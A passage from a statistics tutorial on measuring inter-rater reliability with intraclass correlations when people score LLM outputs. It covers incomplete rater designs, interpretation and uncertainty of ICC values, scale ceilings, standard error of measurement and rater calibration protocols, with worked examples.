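The gap between consistency and absolute agreement depends on the noise. In their simulations with 20 subjects and three raters, the ratio of consistency to absolute agreement averaged 1.00 when the raters were equally severe. When the standard deviations of severity and noise were both half that of the true scores, consistency was 22% higher than absolute agreement on average. Doubling the standard deviation of the noise, with the same differences in severity, reduced the gap to 13%.

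This is a good check on severity, and reporting both values removes the temptation to pick one. The importance of a large gap still depends on how the team uses the ratings. It is harmless if the team only ranks outputs from a complete design, but serious if the team has a pass mark. The check also needs a complete table, because otherwise a rater's low average may mean only that the rater received worse outputs.

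### When raters score different outputs

Specialists are expensive, so teams often split the work. Suppose raters A, B and C from the previous section's example score the six outputs in rotating pairs.

| Output | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B | A, C | B, C |

Rater A scores 0.39 points above the average of the three raters, B 0.22 above and C 0.61 below. An output rated by A and B therefore gains 0.31 points on average, while one rated by B and C loses 0.19. Two equally good outputs can differ by half a point because of who rated them. In a complete design, severity cancels when the team compares outputs. Here part of it remains, so the consistency ICC must count that part as error.

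Ten Hove and colleagues measure the part that remains with a factor called q, which they take from earlier work by Robert Brennan on generalizability theory, a framework for splitting measurement error by source. For any two outputs, divide the number of raters they share by the product of their numbers of raters. Then average this over all pairs of outputs and subtract the result from 1/k:

q = 1/k − average of [shared raters / (raters of one output × raters of the other)]

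In the example, k is 2. Output 1 shares both raters with output 4, which gives 2 / (2 × 2) = 0.5, and one rater with each of the other four outputs, which gives 0.25 each. The average, (0.5 + 4 × 0.25) / 5 = 0.3, is the same for every output, so q = 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2.

The error variance for the consistency of a mean score is then

q × rater variance + remainder variance / k

With the variances from the previous section, this is 0.2 × 0.256 + 0.189 / 2 = 0.146, so ICC(Q,2) is 1.378 / (1.378 + 0.146), or 0.90. The next table shows how ICC(Q,2) changes with the overlap when two raters score each output.

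| Design | q | Consistency | Absolute agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same two raters for every output | 0 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Three raters in rotating pairs | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| A new pair of raters for every output | 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

As the overlap shrinks, consistency falls until it equals absolute agreement. Absolute agreement stays the same because it already counts all the variance in rater severity as error. Rotating raters therefore makes scores less reliable for ranking outputs but not for comparing them with a pass mark, and ten Hove and colleagues note that incomplete designs can even make the estimates more accurate.

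When some outputs have more raters than others, k becomes the harmonic mean of the numbers of raters, which is one divided by the average of 1/(number of raters) across outputs. Ten Hove and colleagues describe a study of parents' behavior in which four raters all scored about 20% of the parents and a single rater scored each of the rest. The ordinary mean is 1.6 raters per parent, but the harmonic mean is 1 / (0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 1), or 1.18. The harmonic mean is lower because the error variance of a mean score is proportional to 1/(number of raters), so extra raters for a few parents don't offset the larger error for the parents with one rater. The same calculation applies to LLM evaluations in which several experts score a sample and one expert scores everything else.

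### Estimating the variances from an incomplete table

The mean-square formulas need a full table. Some programs drop every row that has a gap, which would leave no rows in the rotating-pairs design. With fewer gaps, dropping rows still wastes scores that the team has paid for. It can also distort the result if, for example, raters tend to skip the longest outputs, because the remaining outputs are no longer typical.

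A linear mixed model avoids this. The analyst lists the scores one per line, each with its output and its rater, and the program finds the output, rater and remainder variances under which the observed scores are most probable. An output with two scores contributes two lines and an output with three contributes three. In R's *lme4* package the model is a single line:

score ~ 1 + (1 | output) + (1 | rater)

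The analyst then puts the three variances into the ICC formula that fits the design. In Kishore's simulated data, the mixed model and the analysis of variance gave the same variances to three decimals when the table was complete. Deleting 3% of the ratings at random changed each variance by at most 0.001, but this is a mild test because real gaps are often larger and less random. Ten Hove and colleagues provide R code that computes the coefficients and their intervals for incomplete designs, using either maximum likelihood or a Bayesian method.

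A mixed model can't correct for a badly planned rotation. If raters A and B score the first half of the outputs and C and D score the second, no rater scores outputs from both halves, so a difference in scores between the halves could come from the outputs or from the raters. Rotating the pairs throughout prevents this without requiring more ratings.

### A rotating panel reported as a complete one

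Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, tested whether an LLM judge agrees with people about one-sentence interpretations of interviews with mathematics teachers. Four trained evaluators rotated so that three scored each of the 60 interpretations and each evaluator scored 45. Their stated reason for using ICC(3,k) was that the rotation assigned different evaluators to each excerpt.

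That is a reason not to use ICC(3,k), which is for designs in which the same raters score everything. The study averaged three scores and used the averages to compare models, so under ten Hove and colleagues' rules it should have used ICC(Q,3).

The published ICC for a single evaluator was 0.545 for accuracy and 0.492 for both nuance and coherence. The corresponding ICCs for the mean were 0.782 and 0.744. The Spearman–Brown formula converts the single-evaluator values into the values for the mean when k is 3, so the calculation probably used a table with three columns. With four evaluators, at least one column in such a table must mix scores from different people, so its mean would not measure any one evaluator's severity.

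The effect is probably small. Each evaluator missed 15 interpretations, so each of the four possible trios scored 15, and q is 0.085, about a quarter of what it would be without any overlap. If 0.545 is a correct consistency value and severity varied as much as the residual, which would be a lot, the reliability of the mean accuracy score would fall from 0.78 to 0.74. Han and colleagues also helpfully report the single-rater values, which show that one evaluator's score is a weak guide. But readers can't calculate the correct coefficient from the paper because it doesn't give the variances. Ten Hove and colleagues ask researchers to report all of them for this reason.

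### When the conclusion is about a model's mean score

Every version so far describes scores for individual outputs. Evaluators usually want to know something else, namely which model is better on average. For a model's mean score over n outputs, with the same k raters scoring them all, the error variance is

output variance / n + rater variance / k + remainder variance / (n × k)

Variance between outputs is the signal in the ICC, but it is part of the error when estimating a model's mean score, because another set of prompts would have produced different outputs and a different mean. A model whose outputs range from excellent to poor will therefore tend to produce a higher ICC and a less certain mean than a model of steadier quality.

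If the same raters also score the competing model, their severity cancels in the comparison. With 30 outputs per model, three raters and the variances from the earlier example, the remaining variance of each model's mean is 1.378 / 30 + 0.189 / 90 = 0.048, which gives a standard error of 0.22 points. The sampling of outputs accounts for 96% of that variance. Increasing the number of raters from three to ten therefore leaves the standard error at 0.22, while doubling the number of outputs reduces it to 0.15. Giving both models the same prompts also helps, because prompt difficulty then affects both.

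Han and colleagues had human scores for only 12 outputs from each of five models, and each model's 12 came from different excerpts. The lowest average was 3.48 for Command R+, and the two highest were 3.94 for Qwen 3 and 4.05 for GPT-5.1. If the scores of each model's outputs had a standard deviation of 0.8 (an assumption, as the paper doesn't report it), the standard error of a difference between two models would be about 0.33. The gap between the top two models is a third of that standard error, and the gap between first and last is less than twice it. An ICC of 0.78 doesn't measure this uncertainty in the model averages.

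Language testers have faced the same problem with students. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, Song, Lee and Jiao (2025) analyzed four texts by each of 30 learners of Chinese. They wanted to measure the learner rather than the text, so they counted the choice of tasks and raters as sources of error. In an LLM evaluation, the model corresponds to the learner and the prompts correspond to the tasks.

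A model can also answer the same prompt differently each time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) splits the variance of a model's score into variance from the questions and variance from the random sampling of answers. Rating studies normally collect one answer per prompt, so they can't separate the two. Prompt wording is another source of error, and *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) criticizes current practice for ignoring it. If a study uses only one wording, adding raters can't show how much the wording mattered.

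Raters still matter for comparisons between models, because the same people score many outputs and bring the same habits to each one. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured the effect of ignoring this. They used 350 conversations that 123 people had all labeled for safety, and simulated a comparison between a model that matched the human labels and a copy with 30% of its responses randomly altered. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for the difference in accuracy was 0.019 when they drew raters afresh for each conversation, and 0.045 when they kept track of each rater across conversations. The effect was larger for social media comments that people had rated in batches of 20. Detecting the worse model by its accuracy took 500 ratings when the analysis ignored the batches and 2,500 when it accounted for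 them.

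## Worked cases and simulations: what a high or low value indicates

The six-output example has an absolute-agreement ICC of 0.76 for a single rater. Researchers usually describe such a value with a verbal label, which depends on the set of labels they use. Two common sets come from Koo and Li and from Cicchetti's *Guidelines, Criteria, and Rules of Thumb* (1994), a paper on psychological tests.

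| ICC | Koo and Li | Cicchetti |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.40 | Poor | Poor |
| 0.40 to 0.49 | Poor | Fair |
| 0.50 to 0.59 | Moderate | Fair |
| 0.60 to 0.74 | Moderate | Good |
| 0.75 to 0.90 | Good | Excellent |
| Above 0.90 | Excellent | Excellent |

An ICC of 0.76 is good on Koo and Li's scale but excellent on Cicchetti's. In *Systematic CT evaluation of reduction and hardware positioning*, de Muinck Keizer, Beerekamp and colleagues (2017) had three raters score scans of 102 surgically repaired heel fractures on 23 items. The ICC was 0.66, which they called good, following Cicchetti, and which Koo and Li would call moderate. When they kept only the 14 items that had each reached 0.60, the ICC rose to 0.77, or "excellent" on Cicchetti's scale. A rise was almost certain, because they chose the items by their ICCs in the same data. They also warn that the discarded items might predict how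 well patients recover.

Both values are ICCs for the mean of three raters' scores. The Spearman–Brown formula converts the 0.66 to a single-rater ICC of 0.39, which is poor under either set of cutoffs.

*Intra-tester and inter-tester reliability of maximum isokinetic hip and knee strength measurements*, a sports medicine study, uses a stricter scheme that counts every ICC below 0.60 as poor. *Test-retest reliability, internal consistency, construct validity and factor structure*, which tests a questionnaire about the risk of falling, uses a scheme from Fleiss in which 0.40 to 0.75 is "fair to good". An ICC of 0.55 can therefore be labelled poor, fair, moderate or fair to good, depending on the scheme.

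Koo and Li write that "there are no standard values for acceptable reliability using ICC". They suggest their labels for studies with at least 30 varied subjects and at least three raters, but papers that quote the labels can easily omit this condition.

Liljequist and colleagues offer a more informative reading, which compares the size of the errors with the spread of the true scores. Rearranging the definition of the ICC gives

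error standard deviation / output standard deviation = √[(1 − ICC) / ICC]

An ICC of 0.5 means the errors are as large as the differences between outputs. At 0.8 they are half as large, at 0.9 a third, and at 0.99 a tenth. In the back-muscle recordings described earlier, with an ICC of 0.71, the error was about 65% of the spread between people. Cicchetti labels 0.71 "good", but the researchers who developed the method did not consider it reliable enough for diagnosis.

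### How uncertain the estimate is

Koo and Li base their reliability labels on the 95% confidence interval rather than the ICC estimate. In their invented example with 30 subjects and three raters, the ICC is 0.932 with an interval of 0.879 to 0.965, so they call the reliability "good to excellent".

For the consistency ICC, the interval comes from the ratio of two mean squares, F = MSR / MSE. If the output effects and the remainders are normally distributed, F divided by the ratio of the two expected mean squares follows a known distribution. This is the F distribution with n − 1 and (n − 1)(k − 1) degrees of freedom, which are 5 and 10 in the six-output example. The calculation has three steps:

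1. F is 4.322 / 0.189, or 22.9.
2. The 97.5% point of the F distribution is 4.24 for 5 and 10 degrees of freedom, and 6.62 for 10 and 5. Dividing 22.9 by 4.24 gives a lower limit for F of 5.40, and multiplying it by 6.62 gives an upper limit of about 151.
3. Putting each limit into ICC = (F − 1) / (F + k − 1) gives 0.59 and 0.98.

The consistency ICC of 0.88 has an interval of about 0.59 to 0.98, which runs from moderate to excellent on Koo and Li's scale, so six outputs are too few to assign a label. Even with their recommended minimum of 30 outputs and three raters, the interval is wide, at about 0.60 to 0.86 for a single-rater consistency ICC of 0.75.

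The confidence interval for absolute agreement has no such simple formula, because it also depends on MSC. McGraw and Wong's approximation gives an interval of about 0.23 to 0.96 for the ICC of 0.76. The interval is wide because the only evidence of how much raters differ in severity is the average scores of three raters.

Rating more outputs doesn't solve the problem of wide confidence intervals. In *Confidence Intervals and Sample Size for the ICC in Two‐Way ANOVA Models*, Mondal, Candel and colleagues (2025) compared seven ways of calculating the interval for absolute agreement, using simulated studies with two to eight raters. The results depended heavily on the ratio of rater variance to remainder variance, which is 1.35 in the six-output example. When the true ICC was 0.7 and this ratio was 1 or more, no method gave an interval narrower than 0.2 on average. With five raters and a ratio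 of 2, the method they found most dependable would give an interval 0.42 wide even with an unlimited number of outputs.

If raters differ little in severity, the study can be much smaller. With a ratio of 0.1 and a true ICC of 0.7, the same method gives an interval 0.2 wide from about 96 outputs with five raters, or about 42 with ten. A team that expects large differences in severity should therefore add raters before it adds outputs.

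The simulations by Liljequist and colleagues show how widely estimates scatter around a known true ICC. With a true ICC of 0.7, ten subjects and three raters, 95% of the estimates fell between about 0.28 and 0.88, so two teams with equally reliable raters could easily report 0.35 and 0.85. An observed ICC of 0.80 in a study of this size means only that the true value is probably between 0.55 and 0.94. With 100 subjects, that interval narrows to 0.74 to 0.85.

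Their simulations also show how differences in severity add to the scatter. The table below is for 20 subjects and three raters, with noise half as large as the spread of true scores.

| Severity spread / true-score spread | True absolute agreement | Middle 95% of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.61 to 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.37 to 0.86 |
| 1.0 | 0.44 | 0.16 to 0.83 |
| 1.5 | 0.29 | 0.08 to 0.78 |

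In the last row, raters differ greatly in strictness, but a panel of three who happen to be about equally strict can still produce an estimate above 0.7. Estimates of the consistency ICC range from 0.60 to 0.90 in every row.

A narrow interval shows that the ICC estimate is precise, but the raters may still be unreliable. *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants* analyzed more than 23,000 reviews of research proposals and found a single-reviewer ICC of 0.26, with an interval of 0.25 to 0.28.

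### When the outputs are too alike

A low ICC can come from careless raters or from outputs of similar quality. The second could happen if a team collected only the first three outputs in the six-output example, which are also the best three.

| Output | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The mean squares are now 1.444 for outputs, 0.778 for raters and 0.111 for the remainder. The estimated variances are 0.444 for outputs, 0.222 for raters and 0.111 for the remainder. ICC(A,1) is the output variance divided by the total variance, 0.444 / 0.778, or 0.57, compared with 0.76 for all six outputs.

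The typical error of a single score, which is the square root of the sum of the rater and remainder variances, shrinks from 0.67 to 0.58 points, so the raters did not get worse. The ICC drops because the output variance falls by two thirds, from 1.378 to 0.444. Had the errors stayed the same size, the ICC would have dropped further, to 0.50. This problem is called restricted range, and it occurs when the outputs are so similar in quality that there is little variance for raters to detect.

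A dispute about how research funders choose proposals shows how a narrow range of quality can lower the ICC. An earlier study had reviewers score 25 proposals that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had already funded. It estimated their ICC at zero and concluded that the reviewers did not agree at all, and other writers then cited it as evidence that peer review is arbitrary. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, checked this with scores for the full range of submissions, using 2,076 proposals to the NIH and 72 that the American Institute of Biological Sciences had reviewed. The single-reviewer ICCs were 0.34 and 0.37. Both estimates fell to zero when they kept only the best proposals and these made up less than about 70% of the total.

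Part of this fall comes from ranking the proposals by the average of the same scores that went into the ICC. Cutting the list therefore removed chance differences between the averages as well as differences in quality. If quality and errors are normally distributed, keeping the best 70% by true quality would still reduce the ICC substantially, from 0.34 to about 0.20.

Software can also contribute to an ICC estimate of zero, because the mixed models recommended earlier for incomplete designs normally set the output variance to exactly zero when the mean squares would give a negative value. Erosheva and colleagues show that this can easily happen with two or three reviewers per proposal, even when the true ICC is above zero.

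Formulas that estimate the full-range ICC from a restricted sample assume that raters make equally large errors at every level of quality. Erosheva and colleagues think this is unlikely in grant review. It is also false in the six-output example, where the error variance is 0.33 for the best three outputs and 0.44 for all six.

### Fluent models and the top of the scale

Current LLMs write fluently on almost any prompt, so raters tend to give most outputs a 4 or a 5 for qualities such as clarity. This may be why the raters in *From Compound Figures to Medical Multi-image Reasoning* agreed so much less about clarity than about correctness.

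The upper limit of the scale makes the problem worse. Suppose the same three raters score six outputs from a better model, each two points better than its counterpart in the original example. Each score rises by two points, up to the maximum of 5.

| Output | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

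The raters give identical scores to the first three outputs only because the scale cannot record the differences they noticed. The output variance falls from 1.378 to 0.400, and ICC(A,1) falls from 0.76 to 0.59.

The ceiling also hides differences in severity. Rater C is still a full point stricter than rater A, but this no longer shows on the first three outputs, so their averages differ by only half a point. The estimated rater variance drops from 0.256 to 0.044. The remainder grows from 0.189 to 0.233 because it now includes some of C's strictness, which affects only some outputs. A team that calibrated its raters on weak outputs and then scored strong ones could mistake this drop in rater variance for a benefit of the calibration.

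### Pooling strong and weak models

Making the outputs more varied is an easy way to raise the ICC without improving the raters. Suppose that outputs from one model have a variance of 0.15 and that the raters' error variance is 0.35. The single-rater ICC is 0.15 / 0.50, or 0.30, which is poor by either set of labels. Now the team adds an equal number of outputs from an older model, which average two points lower but have the same variance. Pooling two equal groups adds a quarter of the squared gap between their means to the output variance, here 1.00. With the raters' error variance unchanged, the ICC becomes 1.15 / 1.50, or 0.77.

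Adding a few deliberately bad outputs has nearly the same effect. If one output in ten is three points worse than the rest, the output variance rises by 0.1 × 0.9 × 9 = 0.81, and the ICC is 0.73.

Pooling outputs from different models and including bad outputs can both be reasonable. The pooled ICC indicates how well raters can tell outputs apart in a set that includes both models, which is useful if the study compares them. It is weak evidence of whether raters can find the worst summaries written by the better model, which a hospital that has adopted that model needs to know. Bad outputs are a fair test of whether raters notice failures, provided that similar failures occur in use. Koo and Li's advice to collect varied samples helps show whether raters can detect differences at all, but the resulting ICC applies only to outputs that vary as much. Researchers who pool models should therefore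 also report an ICC for each model. Because the ICC depends on how much the outputs vary, a calibration set that mixes good and bad outputs can produce a higher ICC than a less varied main set, even if the raters score both equally well.

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a high ICC across all items can hide much lower agreement on some tasks. Twelve graduate students and six LLMs scored 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks. The tasks ranged from judging how similar two sentences are (STS-B) to rating summaries of news articles (SummEval). On a scale from 0 to 5, the ICC for the panel of LLMs was 0.94 across all items, but 0.63 for answers to open-ended questions and 0.57 for summaries. Li and colleagues call this a "reliability illusion". A reader who saw only the pooled value would trust the LLMs' scores for summaries too much.

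The students' ICC was 0.96 overall and at least 0.88 on every benchmark. The comparison with the LLMs favors the students somewhat, because the values appear to be for each panel's mean rating and there were twice as many students as LLMs. By the Spearman–Brown formula, six students would still have had an ICC of about 0.87 for the summaries.

Li and colleagues also compared the students' mean scores with the LLMs' mean scores. The average difference was 10.0% of the scale for summaries, or half a point out of five, and 10.2% for sentence similarity. Yet the ICC was 0.58 for summaries and 0.91 for sentence similarity. The most likely reason is that pairs of sentences range from unrelated to nearly identical, while the summaries were closer to one another in quality. On the open-ended questions, the average difference was smaller, at 8.5%, but the ICC was also lower, at 0.52.

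### How many points the scale should have

That study's main purpose was to find out whether the range of the rating scale matters. Each student scored all 150 items on each of three scales (0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100), with at least a week between sessions for the same benchmark. The items were in random order each time.

| Scale | ICC, student panel | ICC, students' mean and LLMs' mean | Average difference, % of scale |
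|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 11.1 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 12.2 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 11.5 |

Li and colleagues conclude that a 0 to 5 scale brings LLM scores closest to human scores, but the evidence is fairly weak. With 150 items, an ICC of 0.85 between two sets of scores has a confidence interval of roughly 0.80 to 0.89, which includes the ICCs for all three scales. Because everyone scored the same items on each scale, a direct test of the differences would be more sensitive, but the paper reports neither a test nor intervals. The best scale also varied by task, with 0 to 100 best for sentence similarity and 0 to 10 best for the open-ended questions. For the students alone, the choice of scale made little difference.

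The study doesn't show what happens on a coarse scale, because raters could give fractional scores, such as 3.7 out of 5, on all three scales. Most rubrics for LLM outputs allow only whole numbers, which can erase real differences.

Merging categories in the six-output example lowers ICC(A,1), even though the judgments behind the scores stay the same. Combining 1 with 2 and 4 with 5 leaves three categories and lowers ICC(A,1) from 0.76 to 0.72. If the raters only pass or fail each output, with 3 as the pass mark, it falls to 0.57. The size of the drop depends on where the category boundaries lie, and it is largest when most outputs fall into one category.

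Beyond a certain point, finer scales probably add little. The two sets of grant reviews had nearly equal ICCs, although one group scored from 1 to 5 in steps of a tenth and the other from 1 to 9 in whole numbers. The proposals and reviewers also differed, so this is only weak evidence. When most outputs are good, describing the top of the scale in more detail is more useful, so that raters can separate an adequate answer from an excellent one.

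### The standard error of measurement

The typical error of a single score, 0.67 points in the six-output example, is known as the standard error of measurement. It belongs next to the ICC in a paper because it is in scale points and doesn't divide by the spread of the outputs. *Repeatability of spinal reflexes of lower limb muscles* reports both for this reason, and calculates the standard error as

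standard error of measurement = SD × √(1 − ICC)

where SD is the standard deviation of the scores. In the example, the total variance is 1.822, so the SD is 1.35, and 1.35 × √(1 − 0.756) is 0.67.

According to *Standard error of measurement and smallest detectable change*, the true score has a 68% chance of lying within one standard error of the observed score and a 95% chance of lying within two. If one rater gives an output a 4 and the standard error is about 0.65, the 95% range runs from 2.7 to beyond the top of the scale. These percentages assume normally distributed errors, so they are approximate on a 5-point scale.

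Many papers instead use √MSE, the consistency version, which is 0.43 in the example. It leaves out severity, an omission that matters when the panel includes a strict rater like C. The strength-measurement study mentioned above calculates its standard error this way but reports absolute-agreement ICCs, so systematic differences count as error in its ICCs but not in its standard error.

Two scores differ by more than measurement error would usually explain if the gap between them exceeds 1.96 × √2 times the standard error. Which standard error to use depends on the comparison. If different raters scored the two outputs, differences in their severity add to the error, and the threshold is 1.85 points. If the same rater scored both, it is 1.21 points. If the same three raters scored both and the team averages their scores, it is 0.70 points.

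The standard error can also mislead when a paper reports it alone.

| Scores | ICC(A,1) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All six outputs | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| The best three only | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| All six, two points better, with a ceiling at 5 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Two raters, ten similar outputs (from the first section) | Below zero | 0.32 |

The last row has the smallest standard error, but those two raters gave nearly everything a 4. Two raters who gave every output a 4 without reading it would agree perfectly and have a standard error of zero. A small standard error with a low ICC is therefore a reason to check the distribution of scores. If nearly all of them are 4s and 5s, the team needs more varied outputs, or a rubric that separates good outputs more finely, before it can tell whether its raters are reliable. If the standard error is also large, the raters do disagree, and more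 varied outputs would only hide the disagreement by raising the ICC.

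## Documented protocols: how raters are calibrated on a pilot set

When raters disagree because one of them is strict or because the rubric is vague, a team can often fix the cause before the main scoring begins. That is the purpose of calibration. A thorough version has eight steps:

1. Choose pilot outputs that range from poor to excellent.
2. Have every rater score all of them alone.
3. Compare the scores separately for each dimension of the rubric.
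4. Discuss the outputs with large gaps, such as two points or more.
5. Revise the rubric, or add notes and examples to it.
6. Repeat the exercise on fresh outputs until discussion turns up no new problems.
7. Freeze the rubric.
8. Score the main set without discussion.

Four protocols from 2026 show how much practice varies. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, 2026) measured how often chatbots comfort users instead of giving the practical help they asked for. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (Sayyad, Emmons et al., 2026) had people rate recordings of a customer-support voice agent. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou et al., 2026) used two raters to check an LLM's coding of survey answers. *SCICONVBENCH* (Somasekharan, Lin et al., 2026) tested whether LLMs ask about missing or contradictory details in a scientific request, and had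 one expert check an LLM judge's scores.

| Study | Raters | Pilot set | Main set | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariel and Laban | 2 | 10 responses | 4,134 responses | Weighted kappa |
| Sayyad and colleagues | 3 | 5 recordings | 209 recordings | Rank correlation, Krippendorff's alpha |
| Ashkinaze and colleagues | 2 | 3 rounds of 20 answers | 200 answers | Cohen's kappa |
| Somasekharan and colleagues | 1 | 5 conversations | 80 conversations | None (one rater) |

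Of the four studies, only the chatbot and science studies rated LLM-generated text, and none used an ICC. Their procedures still apply here, and we can use the six-output example from the earlier sections to work out how each step would affect an ICC.

### Choosing the pilot outputs

Raters can't work out what separates a 2 from a 3 if the pilot set contains neither. With current LLMs, ten outputs drawn at random may all deserve a 4 or a 5. The problem was worse for Ashkinaze and colleagues, whose raters judged whether a participant's opinion on a policy had already been firm before the study. Only about one answer in ten showed this, so a random set of 20 would have contained about two. In each round, they drew ten answers at random and ten that an LLM had marked as positive using a draft of the codebook.

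A varied pilot set can produce a higher ICC than the main set will, and the voice-agent recordings show how large this effect can be. Sayyad and colleagues deliberately damaged 57 of the 209 recordings, for example by adding noise. The average rank correlation between raters for audio clarity was 0.47 across all the recordings but only 0.07 for the 152 natural conversations.

The survey study's main set was also varied, because half of its 200 answers came from a sample with extra positive cases. Ashkinaze and colleagues handled this well by also reporting agreement for the random half separately. Kappa was 0.83 for all 200 answers and 0.80 for the random 100, where the interval was wide (0.56 to 0.96) because so few answers were positive.

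### Scoring alone, then comparing by dimension

Independent scores show where raters differ before they influence one another. The three voice-agent raters scored their five pilot recordings without seeing one another's ratings, then met with a moderator and went through the disagreements one dimension at a time.

The four raters in *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards* (Gan, Mooney and colleagues, 2025) were graduate students who compared pairs of LLM-written reports about charts. They reviewed the pilot reports together. This is quicker than having them rate separately first, but it leaves no record of how each person would have judged alone, so the team can't tell who was strict or which definition caused trouble. One confident rater may also settle the meaning of the rubric before the others have formed a view.

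Comparing raters on each dimension separately matters because a rater can be strict on one and lenient on another. In the voice-agent study's main set, the second rater gave the highest average score on five of the eight dimensions but averaged 2.24 on interruption quality, against 3.43 and 3.92 for the other two raters. Interruption quality covers clicks and distortion when the caller and the agent talk over each other. Comparing only the raters' overall averages would have hidden the second rater's strictness on this dimension.

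That gap of 1.68 points remained after calibration. It implies a rater variance of about 0.75, so the raters typically differed from their average by 0.86 points, compared with 0.51 in the six-output example. All three scores fell within one point of each other for only 18% of the recordings. Differences in severity explain only part of the disagreement, because the rank correlations between pairs of raters were also low on this dimension, at 0.13 to 0.41. Sayyad and colleagues give these averages for the main set only, so it is unclear whether the meeting narrowed the gap.

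### Which variance each repair changes

In the six-output example, discussion could reveal two problems. Rater C scores everything a point lower than rater A, and rater B gave output 5 a 3 when A gave it a 2 and C gave it a 1. Suppose the raters discuss one or both problems and then score six new outputs of the same quality as the first six.

| What changes | Rater variance | Remainder variance | ICC(A,1) | ICC(C,1) |
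|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.256 | 0.189 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| C scores one point higher throughout | −0.022 | 0.189 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| B gives output 5 a 2 | 0.244 | 0.089 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.022 | 0.089 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Correcting C's strictness removes the rater variance and leaves the remainder as it was, so only absolute agreement rises.

The absolute-agreement ICC ends up slightly above the consistency ICC because the raters' averages are now closer together than noise would normally leave them, which makes the estimate of rater variance negative. The negative estimate means only that the scores show no remaining difference in severity between raters.

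A clearer definition reduces the remainder variance. If the raters agree on what a 3 requires and B therefore gives output 5 a 2, that variance falls by more than half. Both ICCs rise, with consistency ending slightly above 0.94. The rater variance hardly changes, because C is still a point below A.

The team should therefore plan the meeting around how it will use the scores. If it only needs consistency from a complete design, the time is better spent discussing output 5 than C's strictness. These calculations cover what discussion could achieve, and training experiments would have to test whether it does so in practice. Discussion can also lead all the raters into the same mistake, which raises the ICC.

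### Changing the rubric

The four studies made different choices about the rubric. The voice-agent team left its anchors (the descriptions attached to points on the scale) unchanged. The raters agreed on how to interpret them, and someone took informal notes. This can work for the raters who took part, but a rater who joins later, or another team repeating the study, gets only the original wording.

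It also left at least two dimensions unresolved. After the main scoring, Sayyad and colleagues concluded that people "simply disagree about what the rubrics mean" for overall fidelity and for how well the agent matches the caller's pace. They recommended rewriting both definitions and repeating the validation. They estimated that a rater needs six to eight minutes per recording, so the three raters had spent roughly 60 to 85 hours on the main set by then. A second pilot round with five fresh recordings would have taken them two hours at most. It might have missed the subtler problems, but it would probably have exposed a gap as large as the one on interruption quality.

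Somasekharan and colleagues revised their rubric after a pilot. Their single expert scored five conversations, and the team compared those scores with reference scores it had agreed on beforehand. Where the scores differed, the team rewrote the rubric and kept the reference scores unchanged. One revision tightened the rule for counting how many of the planted problems the model had asked about. Another clarified when a model earns half credit for partly preserving what the user wanted.

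This procedure tests whether a newcomer reads the rubric as its creators intended, which is useful even with several raters. It assumes the reference scores are right, but sometimes the newcomer will have noticed something the creators missed. With only one rater, researchers also cannot estimate severity or agreement between people. Somasekharan and colleagues say this and describe their results as a comparison of the judge with a single expert.

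Ariel and Laban's rubric is a good example of a definition that gives raters a procedure to follow. Their raters had to judge how far reassurance had displaced useful content, which could easily become an argument about tone. Under the rubric, raters mentally delete the purely supportive sentences and look at what is left. They score the reply 0 or 1 if the remainder is still a complete reply, 2 if it is noticeably thin, and 3 if almost nothing remains.

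Even so, the two raters agreed least on this dimension, with a weighted kappa of 0.76, compared with 0.91 for each of the other two. Raters may still differ about which sentences are purely supportive. The scores may also have varied less on this dimension, which would lower kappa even if the rule had no fault.

Both raters had helped to write the rubric, and Ariel and Laban acknowledge that such people agree "almost by construction". They therefore recruited two outsiders to score 191 of the responses. The outsiders' quadratically weighted kappa for displacement was 0.79, close to the insiders' 0.82 on the same responses. This kappa is nearly the same as the absolute-agreement ICC for a single rater. The similar results are fairly strong evidence that the agreement comes from the written rubric and not just from the insiders' shared history.

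### Fresh outputs, then a frozen rubric

A revised rubric needs testing on outputs that the raters haven't discussed. Ashkinaze and colleagues drew 20 new answers for each of three pilot rounds. In each round, the two raters coded the answers alone, compared their codes, discussed every disagreement and revised the codebook. They stopped when they no longer disagreed about how to apply it. The raters then coded a separate sample of 200 answers, without discussing any of them, to measure agreement. None of the 60 pilot answers were in that sample. Of the four protocols, this is the only one that clearly includes all eight steps.

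The rubric has to stay the same after the last calibration round. If a team sharpens a definition halfway through the main set, the early and late scores measure slightly different things, and the team would have to score the early outputs again. The problem is worst when the early outputs come from one model and the late ones from another, because the change in the rubric then looks like a difference between the models.

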